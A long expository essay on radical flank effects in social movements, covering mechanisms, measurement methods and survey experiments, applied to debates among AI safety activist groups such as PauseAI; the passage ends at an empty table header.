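# Radical Flank Effects and AI Safety Activism

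## What a radical flank is

A radical flank is a group within a social movement whose goals or tactics outsiders see as more extreme than those of the movement's other groups. The groups outsiders find more acceptable are the moderates. A radical flank effect occurs when the radical flank causes the moderates to gain or lose public support, money, access to officials or concessions. The effect is positive when the moderates gain and negative when they lose. Sociologists developed the idea from the American civil rights and women's movements, and researchers have since applied it to labour unions, environmentalism, animal advocacy and uprisings against dictators.

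Haines's encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, describes a process involving radicals, moderates, and third parties outside the movement. Much of the effect comes from how the third parties react. A donor, a minister or a newspaper reader sees what the radicals do and treats the moderates better or worse as a result.

AI safety activism is organised public pressure on governments and companies to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over very capable systems. Some groups ask for rules and testing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Others, such as PauseAI and Stop AI, want companies to stop building more capable systems. A pause would be temporary or conditional, while a halt would be open-ended or permanent. The activists argue about radical flanks because all these groups address the same officials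 and public. A loud campaign for a halt might make testing rules look like a sensible compromise, or it might lead ministers to dismiss everyone who worries about AI as a crank.

### Where the term comes from

Jo Freeman, a political scientist and feminist organiser, used the phrase "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation* for the more revolutionary women's groups, beside which other feminist organisations could look respectable. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, read her book as evidence of a positive effect, in which lesbian and socialist feminists strengthened the bargaining position of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women (NOW) by pushing for more than the mainstream groups would.

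Freeman (1975) describes a small example of the pattern. After a national women's strike in August 1970, NOW chapters often grew by as much as 50 to 70 percent. Many of the newcomers were housewives with no political experience, who preferred NOW to the small, loosely run women's liberation groups partly because it "seemed more respectable" and partly because it was easier to find.

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in the 1980s, when he was arguing against the common view that Black militants in the civil rights movement had provoked a "white backlash" and so damaged the moderate organisations. Haines thought the turmoil had helped those organisations, based partly on records of their outside income. Morgan (1990), reviewing Haines's 1988 book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, says Haines defined the effect as the helpful or harmful consequences for moderates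 of what radicals do. Activists who use "the radical flank effect" to mean only the benefit therefore leave out the harm that the definition also covers.

Freeman and Haines also studied rather different kinds of radical. Freeman's radicals stood out for their goals. Haines's case included the militant ideology of Black Power, but also urban riots, which are radical because of what people do in them.

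### Radical goals and radical tactics

Chenoweth and Schock reviewed the research on social movements and on civil resistance and found three criteria that scholars use to distinguish radicals from moderates. The first is method, with nonviolent direct action ranked as more radical than conventional politics, and violence as more radical than either. The second is how much change a group seeks, from reform to revolution. The third is disposition, which includes violent rhetoric, an exclusive ideology and an unwillingness to compromise.

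The most important distinction is between goals and methods, because a group can be radical in one and mild in the other. Writing about the women's movement, Freeman said the labels "reformist" and "radical" "tell us nothing of relevance". Some groups called reformist had platforms that would have changed American society beyond recognition, while those called radical mostly did educational work.

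The table places one real group in each combination.

| | Moderate tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate goals | Humane Society of the United States: better treatment of animals, through lobbying and public campaigns | Insulate Britain: government-funded home insulation, through sit-down blockades of motorways |
| Radical goals | The Vegan Society: an end to human use of animals, through education and food labelling | Earth Liberation Front: revolutionary resistance to industrial capitalism, through vandalism and arson |

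Groups are easy to classify when their goals and tactics are both moderate or both radical. Faunalytics' *The Rhetorical Dimensions Of Radical Flank Effects*, a research summary for animal advocates, places the Humane Society among the long-standing moderates and contrasts such groups with more ideologically radical ones like People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. The Earth Liberation Front was radical in both goals and tactics. *The Rhetoric of Eco-Revolutionary Activism* (2017) describes how a small clandestine circle formed it in the 1990s out of frustration with both mainstream and radical environmentalism. Industry, government and the established environmental groups all came to oppose it.

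People talk past each other about groups that are radical in their demands or their tactics, but not both. Insulate Britain blocked roads to demand home insulation, which few people in Britain objected to, though a great many objected to the group. If support for insulation had fallen after the blockades, that would have been evidence about the effect of blocking roads, but very little evidence about the effect of making an extreme demand politely. A group more like the Vegan Society would be a better case for studying that.

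Radical tactics can be disruptive, destructive or violent. Disruptive tactics interrupt ordinary activity without damaging anything, such as by sitting down in a road or occupying an office. Destructive tactics damage property. Violent tactics injure people or threaten to. Blockades, occupations and sabotage are all forms of direct action, which is protest that interferes with the target itself instead of asking others to act.

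Researchers disagree about what counts as violence. Chenoweth and Schock reserve the word for harm or threats to people, such as armed attacks and beatings. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues also count sabotage in *The Radical Flank* (2024), a pair of psychological experiments on environmental protest. The paper opens with Ruby Montoya and Jessica Reznicek, who confessed in 2017 to destroying machinery and damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States, at a cost of millions of dollars. If nobody was in danger, their sabotage was nonviolent under Chenoweth and Schock's definition but violent under the broader one. Two studies of "violent flanks" can therefore reach opposite results simply because they looked at different acts. Arson is hard to classify under any definition, since whoever sets fire to a building cannot be sure it is empty.

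### Moderate in whose eyes

Haines calls a group radical or moderate according to how legitimate the relevant outside audiences find its aims, language and tactics. Different audiences will therefore classify the same group differently, even in the same year.

Whether NOW seemed radical depended on who was judging it. Housewives who joined after 1970 saw it as the respectable choice. Younger feminists dismissed it as "reformist", which annoyed older members who thought of themselves as radicals. In 1976 NOW sent people to the Republican Party's national convention, where a Republican women's group was trying to keep the Equal Rights Amendment in the party platform. According to Freeman (1978), NOW was "considered to be 'pinko'" there, and people worried that its presence would taint the Republican women's efforts. NOW had benefited from having more radical groups beside it, but at the convention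 it was the radical flank, and it left when asked.

Some scholars also include a conservative flank. *Waves of Contention* (2015), a study of the civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements in the United States, describes this flank as helping to link a movement to state officials, with the moderates connecting it to the radicals. A moderate organisation then has a flank on each side, and can look extreme to the officials its conservative allies deal with but timid to its radical allies.

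What counts as radical also changes over time, and a position that once marked out the flank can become the policy of a mainstream organisation. In 1969 and 1970 Betty Friedan, one of NOW's founders, tried to purge it of lesbians, whom she called the "lavender menace". By 1973 NOW had resolved to support civil rights laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation. Many members still feared for its image, but three years of argument in the feminist press, the small groups and NOW's own chapters had turned the subject into a civil rights question.

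### Four outcomes that people confuse

Someone who claims that radicals "help" or "hurt" a cause could be talking about what happens to the moderates, what happens to the radicals themselves, what the public thinks about the issue, or what the government or company in question does. Only the effect on the moderates is a radical flank effect in Haines's sense, but writers often use the term for all four.

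An invented case shows how they come apart. A fertiliser plant pollutes a river. Friends of the River, a moderate group, petitions the town council for a limit on what the plant may discharge. A second group, Shut It Down, wants the plant closed, and its forty members chain themselves to the gates for two weeks. Suppose that by the end of the month:

- donations to Friends of the River have risen from £2,000 to £5,000, so the moderates have gained;
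- half the members of Shut It Down have quit after a round of arrests, so the radicals have lost;
- the share of residents who call the pollution a serious problem has fallen from 60 to 52 percent, because they now associate the subject with the blockade, so opinion on the issue has worsened;
- the council, anxious to reopen the gates, has passed the discharge limit, so policy has improved.

The blockade looks like a mistake if judged only by the opinion poll, but a triumph if judged only by the council's vote. Even the policy result depends on which group's goals are used to judge it. Friends of the River got everything it had asked for, while the plant that Shut It Down wanted closed is still running, and its operator can now cite a permit.

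Real studies show the same split. Dasch and colleagues asked people to read made-up newspaper articles about two protest groups, then measured their willingness to join or donate. In a British experiment, the moderate group gained support when a violent group appeared beside it. In an American one, the clear change was that the violent group lost support when it appeared beside a moderate one. Neither result establishes how opinion on the issue changes, because a reader can decline to join either group and still think that both have a point. Devashree Gupta, a political scientist, proposed in 2002 that researchers record outcomes for moderates and radicals together, since both can gain, both can lose, or one can gain while the other loses.

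The dispute over the civil rights movement is partly a mix-up of this kind. Chenoweth and Schock object that Haines treated funding and support, which are means, as final results. As counterevidence, they cite the political scientist Omar Wasow, who found that in the 1960s and 1970s, American counties near violent protests voted more heavily Republican, while nonviolent protest moved voters towards the Democrats. But moderate organisations could have received more money in the same years that voters turned away. If so, Haines and Wasow can both be right, and the disagreement is about which result matters more and over how long a period.

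The audience also matters. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* includes one scholar's advice to examine government, the public and the corporate world separately. A company may settle quickly to end a protest, whatever the public thinks of the protesters, while an elected official has more reason to care about public opinion.

### The proposed mechanisms

Scholars and activists have suggested many routes by which radicals might change things for moderates. Eight of them come up most often:

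- Contrast: moderates look more reasonable because a more extreme group is in view.
- Guilt by association, which psychologists call assimilation: dislike of the radicals spreads to the moderates.
- Money: donors alarmed by the radicals give to the moderates as the safer option, or stop giving to the cause at all.
- Bargaining: radicals create a crisis, and the authorities or a company end it by making a deal with the moderates.
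- News attention: disruption puts an issue in the news, though the coverage may dwell on the disruption.
- Repression: the state responds to the radicals with arrests, surveillance or new laws that fall on the whole movement.
- Shifts in what counts as an acceptable demand: an extreme proposal makes lesser ones sound ordinary, and so widens the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without being seen as extreme.
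- Attacks by opponents: companies, politicians and commentators hold up the radicals as the true face of the movement.

Radicals can make moderates look reasonable by contrast or discredit them by association, and the result depends a good deal on whether onlookers can tell the groups apart. In the Texas women's movement, which campaigned for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s, open conflict between the groups seems to have made this easier. McCammon, Bergner and Arch found in *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) that moderates gained openings with political elites by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals. Contrast also works for companies. When BP acknowledged in 1997 that people were changing the climate, it looked moderate largely because ExxonMobil still rejected the idea.

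Chenoweth and Schock list other mechanisms that apply mainly where a movement faces a violent state. Armed groups may protect unarmed protesters from attack, as the Deacons for Defense and Justice protected civil rights workers in Louisiana in 1964. A culture of opposition may spread from armed groups to unarmed ones. But fewer people may turn out once there is shooting, and the public may feel less outrage when soldiers attack a crowd that has armed allies.

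Several of these mechanisms can operate in one campaign and have opposite effects. Armed guards might keep marchers alive but frighten others away from joining. As Chenoweth and Schock point out, the measured effect could then be zero. Effects can also cancel out across campaigns, if a flank helps in one country and a different flank does harm in another. A study that finds no overall effect may therefore be averaging large positive and negative effects.

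## How researchers measure the effect

To measure a radical flank effect, researchers compare what happened to the moderates with what would have happened to them if the radicals had not been there:

effect = Y(flank present) − Y(flank absent)

Y is the outcome a researcher studies, such as donations to the moderates, their support in polls or their meetings with ministers. Both terms refer to the same moderates over the same period.

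When a movement has a radical flank, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In the invented river case, donations to Friends of the River rose from £2,000 to £5,000 during the blockade. The blockade's effect is the difference between £5,000 and what the group would have raised without it, which may not be £2,000. If a mass death of fish would have pushed donations to £4,500 anyway, the blockade added only £500. If the dead fish would have brought in £6,000, the blockade cost the group £1,000. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcome, and their methods differ mainly in how well they do so.

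### Historical records and country comparisons

In a historical case study, a researcher uses archives and interviews with participants to write an account of who did what, in what order and why. This is a good way to learn how an effect might have come about. For example, a letter from a donor explaining that the riots had frightened him into giving would be evidence of a mechanism that a poll could easily miss. The weakness is that the historian has to judge what would have happened without the radical flank.

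Historians also tend to pick famous movements, and they rarely write about moderates who faded away beside a radical group. Research on environmental campaigns leans towards success in the same way. In *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action*, which covers 113 studies, 37 papers claimed complete success and only 18 claimed mostly failure. The reviewers asked for more studies of failure.

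A time series replaces the narrative with numbers, such as a group's income each year or the number of news articles about it each month. Haines did this with the outside income of civil rights organisations. A long series at least shows whether income was already rising before the radicals appeared. However, the researcher may mistake the effect of a recession or a new law in the same year for that of the radicals.

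Moderates' success or failure can also cause radicals to emerge. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that a group may turn to radical tactics as a last resort because the moderates are getting all the attention. The moderates' success would then have produced the radicals, though a chart would suggest the reverse. The Earth Liberation Front, by contrast, grew out of frustration with other environmentalists. If radicals tend to appear when moderates are failing, they will look harmful even where they did no harm.

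Cross-national datasets reduce the reliance on famous cases by including many campaigns. Each row is a campaign, with columns for whether it had a radical flank, whether it won, and other traits such as its size. The researcher then estimates whether campaigns with a flank won more often than similar campaigns without one. Chenoweth and Schock found no significant overall effect of armed flanks, while Dasch and colleagues list two other studies of campaign progress that found a positive effect. However, campaigns in different countries are poor comparisons for each other, and a yes-or-no column for "armed flank" can group a few men guarding a church with a guerrilla army.

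### Experiments with invented groups

Survey experiments are the best stand-in for experiments on real movements, because researchers can randomly assign what each participant reads. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online, with 2,772 participants in all. In the one on animal rights, participants first read about an invented group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over delivery trucks. The researchers also varied this group's demands, from better conditions on farms to a complete end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of an invented moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

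Since the two sets of readers were alike on average, any large difference in how they rated the moderates must come from what they had read about the other group. Simpson and colleagues found that the moderates gained slightly when that group used radical tactics. They compared a radical second group with a moderate one, which is slightly different from comparing it with no second group at all.

These experiments are artificial. Participants have never heard of the groups, so the researchers are measuring a first impression. People also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues admit may favour a contrast effect, whereas guilt by association might need more time to develop. The moderates in the story don't disavow anyone, and no opponent claims that the two groups are the same. Researchers usually measure what people say they think or would do, rather than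 anything they have done.

### How many people an experiment needs

Simpson and colleagues found a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderates was 5.25 among people who had read about a radical group and 5.01 among those who had not. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was about 1.7, so the gap of 0.24 is about 0.14 standard deviations. The climate experiment used a different scale, but its averages of 73.15 and 69.31, with a standard deviation of about 27.8, also differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person who had read about the radicals and one who had not, the first would be more supportive only about 54 percent of the time.

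Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, and they count an effect as detected if luck alone would produce a result that large less than 5 percent of the time. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

In this formula, d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent target, and the 2 is there because both groups contribute random error. With d = 0.14, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0196, or 800 people in each group. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

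| Effect on support for the moderates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (Dasch and colleagues, British experiment) | 63 |
| 0.16 (Dasch and colleagues, American experiment) | 613 |
| 0.14 (Simpson and colleagues) | 800 |

Dasch and colleagues had roughly 150 to 165 people per group, which is plenty to detect an effect of 0.50 but far too few to detect one of 0.16. They could not distinguish the American result from zero. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, then repeated the British experiment on 127 Americans and found an effect of 0.03. He had chosen his sample size to detect an effect of 0.50.

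The margin of error around Kane's result runs from about −0.3 to +0.4, so the apparent contradiction may not be real. His data are hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.50 but compatible with one of 0.14. A study of his size would detect a true effect of 0.14 only about one time in eight. To be statistically significant, its estimate would have to be at least 0.35, two and a half times the true effect. Small studies that report an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it, and if journals prefer clear results, the exaggerated estimates are more likely to be published.

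Sample size can't explain every disagreement between studies. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a survey experiment on 8,001 French citizens, compared four kinds of protest with a control condition and found no evidence that extreme tactics increased support for a more moderate climate group. If the five conditions were of equal size, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.10. I would therefore treat an effect of 0.14 as an open question.

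### Surveys around real protests

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people before and after a real protest. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes one such survey from November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. Pollsters questioned 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards, asking both times about a moderate group, Friends of the Earth. The whole country had seen the same news, so there was no control group. The COP27 climate summit also overlapped with the protests.

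In an invented example, support for Friends of the River in one town rises from 40 to 46 percent after a blockade. The blockaders claim credit for the increase. But national television showed a documentary about poisoned rivers that same week, and support rose by the same amount in a similar town with no blockade. To avoid crediting the blockade with the documentary's effect, researchers subtract the second town's change from the first's. Their best estimate of the blockade's effect is therefore zero.

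Besides comparing support before and after, Social Change Lab checked whether the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most had also warmed most to Friends of the Earth, and found that they had. That helps, but another cause could still explain the result. Suppose half the people in the blockaded town follow the news closely. Their support rises from 40 to 50 percent because they watched the documentary, while support in the other half rises from 40 to 42 percent. The news followers are also the ones who heard about the blockade. Awareness of the blockade will then correlate with rising support, even though the blockade had no effect.

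Social Change Lab replies that if the summit explained all the changes, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil might be expected to go with growing support for climate policies, and it did not. This is reasonable, but summit coverage could have affected people's views of a charity and of a policy differently. The low p-values make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out the summit. Social Change Lab also acknowledges that asking about both groups back to back may have sharpened the contrast between them.

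### Rain and sudden events

A natural experiment uses a chance event in place of random assignment. For example, rain on the day of a protest keeps some people at home but has little to do with local politics. Researchers can therefore compare later votes in places where it rained and places where it stayed dry, after allowing for how rainy each place usually is. *Do protests work*, a critical review, focuses on natural experiments and leaves out purely observational studies. It includes research on the conservative Tea Party movement, research on Black Lives Matter and the 2020 presidential election, and Wasow's research on the 1960s.

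The timing of an event can serve the same purpose. If a riot breaks out during a survey, researchers can compare people who answered before it with people who answered after. Dasch and colleagues cite a study by Muñoz and Anduiza (2019), which found that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement.

These designs deal well with reverse causation, but they often measure something other than the radical flank effect. Rainfall studies use changes in protest turnout caused by the weather, usually to estimate the effect on votes. That provides little evidence about whether a moderate organisation gained from having radicals beside it. In studies of sudden events, people who answer a survey late may differ from those who answer early, and the comparison usually covers only a short period.

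### Text analysis

Researchers can also look for the effect in news articles and reader comments. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026), Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues collected 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. A language model scored how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, a moderate group known for authorised marches, and the team checked a sample of the scores against those of three human coders. They tested whether the scores changed after coverage of Last Generation, a more radical group that blocked traffic. The direction of the short-term effect in the comments depended on the outlet's politics.

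Mayrhofer and colleagues used coverage of Fridays for Future itself as the missing term. They counted an effect as positive if Last Generation coverage predicted friendlier texts about the moderates than Fridays for Future coverage did. In the news articles, support for the moderates held steady after a burst of Last Generation coverage and fell after a burst of Fridays for Future coverage. That difference counts as a positive effect even though support for the moderates didn't rise. The method also compares two kinds of coverage, which isn't quite the same as comparing a world with radicals to one without them.

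The comments are also an imperfect measure because people who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, most of the activity was on a few outlets, and some of it may have been automated.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

Laboratory studies tend to find that disruption harms the group that uses it, whatever its effect on moderate groups. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), participants in six experiments were less supportive of movements that used extreme tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and in five of the six they also became less supportive of the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two more experiments in which people saw disruptive climate activists as more immoral and identified with them less. Studies of real groups more often find no harm, or even some benefit. Social Change Lab's polling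 on an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign found no loss of support for climate policies.

Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of study capture different stages of the public's response. People reading about a group for the first time may mostly feel annoyed or threatened. After months of similar stories, they may have got used to the protests or stopped paying attention. Mayrhofer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the initial harm faded within months and could even reverse.

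The field results also have less flattering explanations. An experimenter makes everyone read about the blockade, but in real life many people barely notice it, which shrinks any average effect. Field surveys can also start too late. About 87 percent of Social Change Lab's respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the M25 protests began, so any bad first impression had probably already done its damage. Finding no further harm in one week is fairly weak evidence that the group had never done any.

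Some field studies find harm, especially from more destructive acts. Besides the Barcelona riot, Dasch and colleagues cite Farrer and Klein (2022), who found that the Green Party received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. To separate first impressions from lasting ones, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, starting when they first hear of a group.

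### Reviews and expert surveys

In a 2025 systematic review of radical flank effects, Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals usually either strengthen or weaken the moderates and seldom leave them unchanged, according to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a summary from the University of Hamburg. Many of the studies found a benefit, while harm seemed more likely when violence was involved. The rarity of null results is a little suspicious. If the true effects are often as small as 0.14, studies with a few hundred participants should produce many null results, so their rarity may mean that such results are less likely to be published.

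Reviews of activism in general have reached firmer conclusions. Thomas-Walters and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (2025) and found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage in a pro-climate direction, though the effect depends on context and tactics. This finding doesn't show whether a movement's radicals help or hinder its moderates, because the movement as a whole could have this effect in either case.

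Experts also view disruption more favourably than the public does. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) surveyed 120 academics, and 69 percent thought disruptive tactics could be effective for issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, which discusses the same results, contrasts this with a YouGov poll in which 78 percent of the British public said disruptive protest hinders the cause. Yet 45 percent of the experts agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire effect.

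How the organisers chose the experts may have affected the results. They listed about 100 academics who edited top journals or whose papers they thought were good, and just over half replied. They also asked these academics to pass the survey on to two or three others. The experts were much more divided about issues with low awareness and support, such as animal advocacy, where 48 percent thought disruptive protest would be at least somewhat effective and 42 percent thought it would be at least somewhat ineffective.

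## Contrast and guilt by association in the public's judgement

Contrast and guilt by association are opposite responses to the same news about a radical group, and psychologists studied both long before anyone applied them to protest.

Suppose a resident of the invented river town reads about Shut It Down's blockade, and the next day a volunteer from Friends of the River asks her to sign a petition. If contrast is at work, the petition seems milder to her because she compares it with the blockade. Like most people, she thinks of herself as reasonable, so she feels closer to a group that now looks reasonable, and she signs. If association is at work, she thinks of both groups as "river protesters". The petitioners then look more extreme to her than they would have on their own, so she feels less like them and refuses to sign.

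Both accounts have the same four steps. A member of the public learns about the radicals, which changes how radical she thinks the moderates are, then how much she identifies with them, and then how much she supports them. The accounts differ on whether she comes to see the moderates as more or less radical.

Simpson and colleagues also considered that a member of the public may be influenced by what she thinks other people believe. If she assumes that her neighbours dislike the blockade, she may infer that they prefer the petition and so feel safer signing it. These processes could all operate in one person at once and partly cancel out, so a researcher who measured only her final support would see only their net effect.

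### A test of the whole chain

Simpson and colleagues recruited 1,116 people for their animal rights experiment and 1,656 for their climate experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They independently varied the tactics and the agenda of the group presented alongside the moderates, creating four versions of that group.

In the climate experiment, the moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully. The neighbouring group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included some advocacy of violence against farmers,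 as well as the blocked traffic and the blood.

The table gives the average ratings of the moderates. The animal rights experiment used 7-point scales and the climate experiment 100-point scales.

| Rating of the moderates | Animal rights: neighbour's tactics moderate | Animal rights: neighbour's tactics radical | Climate: neighbour's tactics moderate | Climate: neighbour's tactics radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
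| How radical their tactics seem | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.14 | 14.94 |
| How radical their agenda seems | 2.17 | 2.01 | 23.15 | 19.05 |
| Identification | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.78 | 59.02 |
| Support | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.31 | 73.15 |

Every rating moved in the direction that contrast predicts. In the climate experiment, people also became more willing to attend one of the moderates' events or sign their petition (48.88 versus 53.13). The gains in support were small, but the moderates had little room to look milder, since people rated their tactics close to the bottom of the scale even when they appeared alongside a peaceful group. These experiments can't show whether a moderate group that people already saw as fairly radical would gain more from the comparison or be easier to confuse with the radicals.

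Simpson and colleagues found that a radical group's effect on support for moderate climate activists did not depend on party. Republicans supported the moderates less overall, but there was no sign that they lumped all climate activists together while Democrats told them apart.

### How firm the explanation is

Simpson and colleagues tested the four-step account with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the climate experiment, the full path, in which radical tactics make moderates seem less radical, people identify with the moderates more, and support for them rises, accounted for between 0.61 and 1.92 points of the 3.84-point gain, or perhaps a third. Much of the rest passed through identification without any change in how radical the moderates' tactics seemed.

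Simpson and colleagues assigned the neighbouring group's tactics at random but only measured identification, so people might identify with a group because they already support it. The researchers acknowledge this, and cite a study that followed people over time and found influence in both directions, though identification affected support more than the reverse. The experiments therefore give good evidence that radical tactics raised support for the moderates, but weaker evidence that identification explains the increase.

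There was also some evidence of guilt by association in the climate experiment. Perceived public opinion accounted for a gain of 5.5 to 9 points, more than the moderates gained in total. The remaining effect must therefore have been negative, at roughly −3.4 points. Simpson and colleagues interpret this as a partial tendency to hold the radicals' tactics against the moderates, which the other processes outweighed. The finding is tentative because people often assume that others share their opinions, and the analysis would then count a person's own support as a belief about the public.

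The short gap between the two descriptions may have favoured contrast, as Simpson and colleagues admit. But participants also answered the same questions about both groups, which tends to make the two sets of answers more alike.

The descriptions were also neutral in tone. *Do Words Matter* (2026), a paper on media coverage of climate activism, points out that real news and social media often pass judgement on activists as they describe them.

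### Extreme demands and extreme tactics

Simpson and colleagues conclude that tactics, not agendas, produce the effect. But support for the moderates in each of the four versions suggests that the answer is less clear-cut.

| Neighbouring group's agenda | Its tactics moderate | Its tactics radical | Gain from radical tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 5.32 | 0.42 |
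| Animal rights, radical agenda | 5.12 | 5.17 | 0.05 |
| Climate, moderate agenda | 68.44 | 73.52 | 5.08 |
| Climate, radical agenda | 70.19 | 72.80 | 2.61 |

In the animal rights experiment, a neighbouring group's radical tactics helped the moderates a good deal when that group wanted better farms, but hardly at all when it wanted an end to eating animals. The difference between the two gains fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.064). The climate experiment found a weaker difference in the same direction (P = 0.366). Pooling the two experiments gives a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, with a p-value still around 0.06, so it remains uncertain whether the group's goal changes the effect of its tactics.

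If the pattern is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The moderates may benefit from contrast with any more extreme group, with a second kind of extremism adding little. In both experiments, support for the moderates was lowest when the other group was moderate in every respect. Alternatively, a group that is extreme in both ways may provoke enough guilt by association to cancel the gain from contrast.

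A lawful campaign for a permanent halt to AI development would combine extreme demands with peaceful methods. For campaigns of this kind, the relevant comparison is between the two versions with moderate tactics. A radical agenda alone went with a rise from 4.90 to 5.12 in the animal rights experiment and from 68.44 to 70.19 in the climate experiment. Both rises are well within the margin of error, so the results are compatible with extreme demands having a small benefit or none.

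The test was also uneven, because its radical tactics were more radical than its radical agendas. In the climate experiment, giving the neighbouring group radical tactics raised ratings of how radical its tactics were by 46 points, while giving it a radical agenda raised ratings of how radical its agenda was by only 26. A more radical agenda might have had a larger effect.

Participants did notice the demands. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda cut support for the flank group itself from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss that radical tactics caused. People strongly disliked the demand to end all use of animals, but this did the moderates no measurable harm. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats a group's actions as better evidence than its stated aims, which groups word carefully to present themselves well.

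In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda raised identification with the moderates by about 0.27 points but raised support by only 0.04. This fits poorly with the idea that identification drives support, because support should have risen by about 0.18 if the two had moved together as they did for tactics. However, the margin of error is wide enough to include both 0.04 and 0.18, and in the climate experiment the radical agenda had no significant effect even on identification.

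### What the movement gains on balance

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them much more than they raised support for the moderates. Support for the first group was 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it was radical, a loss of 0.95 points, while the moderates gained 0.24. The gain would offset the loss only if a point of support for the moderates mattered about four times as much as a point for the radicals.

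A lobbying organisation that depends on public goodwill may benefit more from an extra point of support than a small group that needs only a few dozen committed people. The comparison also assumes that the radicals would otherwise have been a popular peaceful group, but they might have stayed at home. Everyone in the experiment had to read about both groups, so the comparison leaves out any publicity that disruption brings.

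Opinion on the issue itself barely changed. Simpson and colleagues asked about matters such as eating less meat and support for climate policies, and found no sign that radical tactics did harm. The climate experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a harm as large as the moderates' gain, so a loss of that size is fairly unlikely, though the experiment could have missed a smaller one.

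### When people judge the movement as a whole

Earlier work by two of the same researchers, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, was less encouraging for radicals. Feinberg got the idea for it when protesters blocked his path on the Berkeley campus, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He supported their cause but found it hard to sympathise with them afterwards. He and Willer then worked with Chloe Kovacheff on the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma*, which had 3,399 participants in total. They defined extreme protest as behaviour that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both.

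In the last three experiments, people judged the extreme protest immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less, and in turn supported it less. Identification is again the last step before support, which is how radicals can lose an onlooker's support while moderates gain it.

Extreme protests reduced support even among people who agreed with the activists. Conservatives became less supportive of the movement after reading about anti-abortion protesters blocking the entrance to a clinic, as did liberals after reading about protesters stopping carloads of Trump supporters on their way to a rally. *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020) quotes Feinberg as saying that extreme anti-Trump protests even made people more willing to support Trump.

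Support for the cause fell in five of these six experiments, but Simpson and colleagues found no such fall in either of theirs, possibly because their participants also read about a peaceful group. Knowing about that group may have let readers reject the stone-throwers without turning against the whole cause. If so, a visible moderate group would help protect support for the cause, but nobody has tested this by varying whether participants read about one.

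The finding about the cause may not hold for every issue. In later climate experiments by Nylund and colleagues (2025), reported in Anthropocene Magazine, extreme protest also reduced support for the movement but raised people's concern about the climate and their intentions to act. Willer himself allows for exceptions. He thinks protesters against a repressive dictatorship might keep their moral standing, because people would see them as striking back at something worse.

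Activists seem to misjudge how the public reacts to extreme action. In a pilot study for *The activist's dilemma*, 114 of 121 activists said they were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they expected it to increase popular support. If radicals generally believe this, few of them are knowingly sacrificing their own reputation to make moderates look good.

### The British and American experiments

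Dasch and colleagues included a movement in which both groups were violent, which let them measure how much radicals lose by having moderates beside them. In their British experiment, 485 people read about a protest against a university's decision to serve fewer green food products at its events. The moderate group, PlanetVeg, demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. The violent version of the other group harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. In the American experiment, 455 people read about a campaign to ban fracking in Uintah County, in which the violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property.

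| Average support, 1 to 7 | British experiment | American experiment |
|---|---|---|
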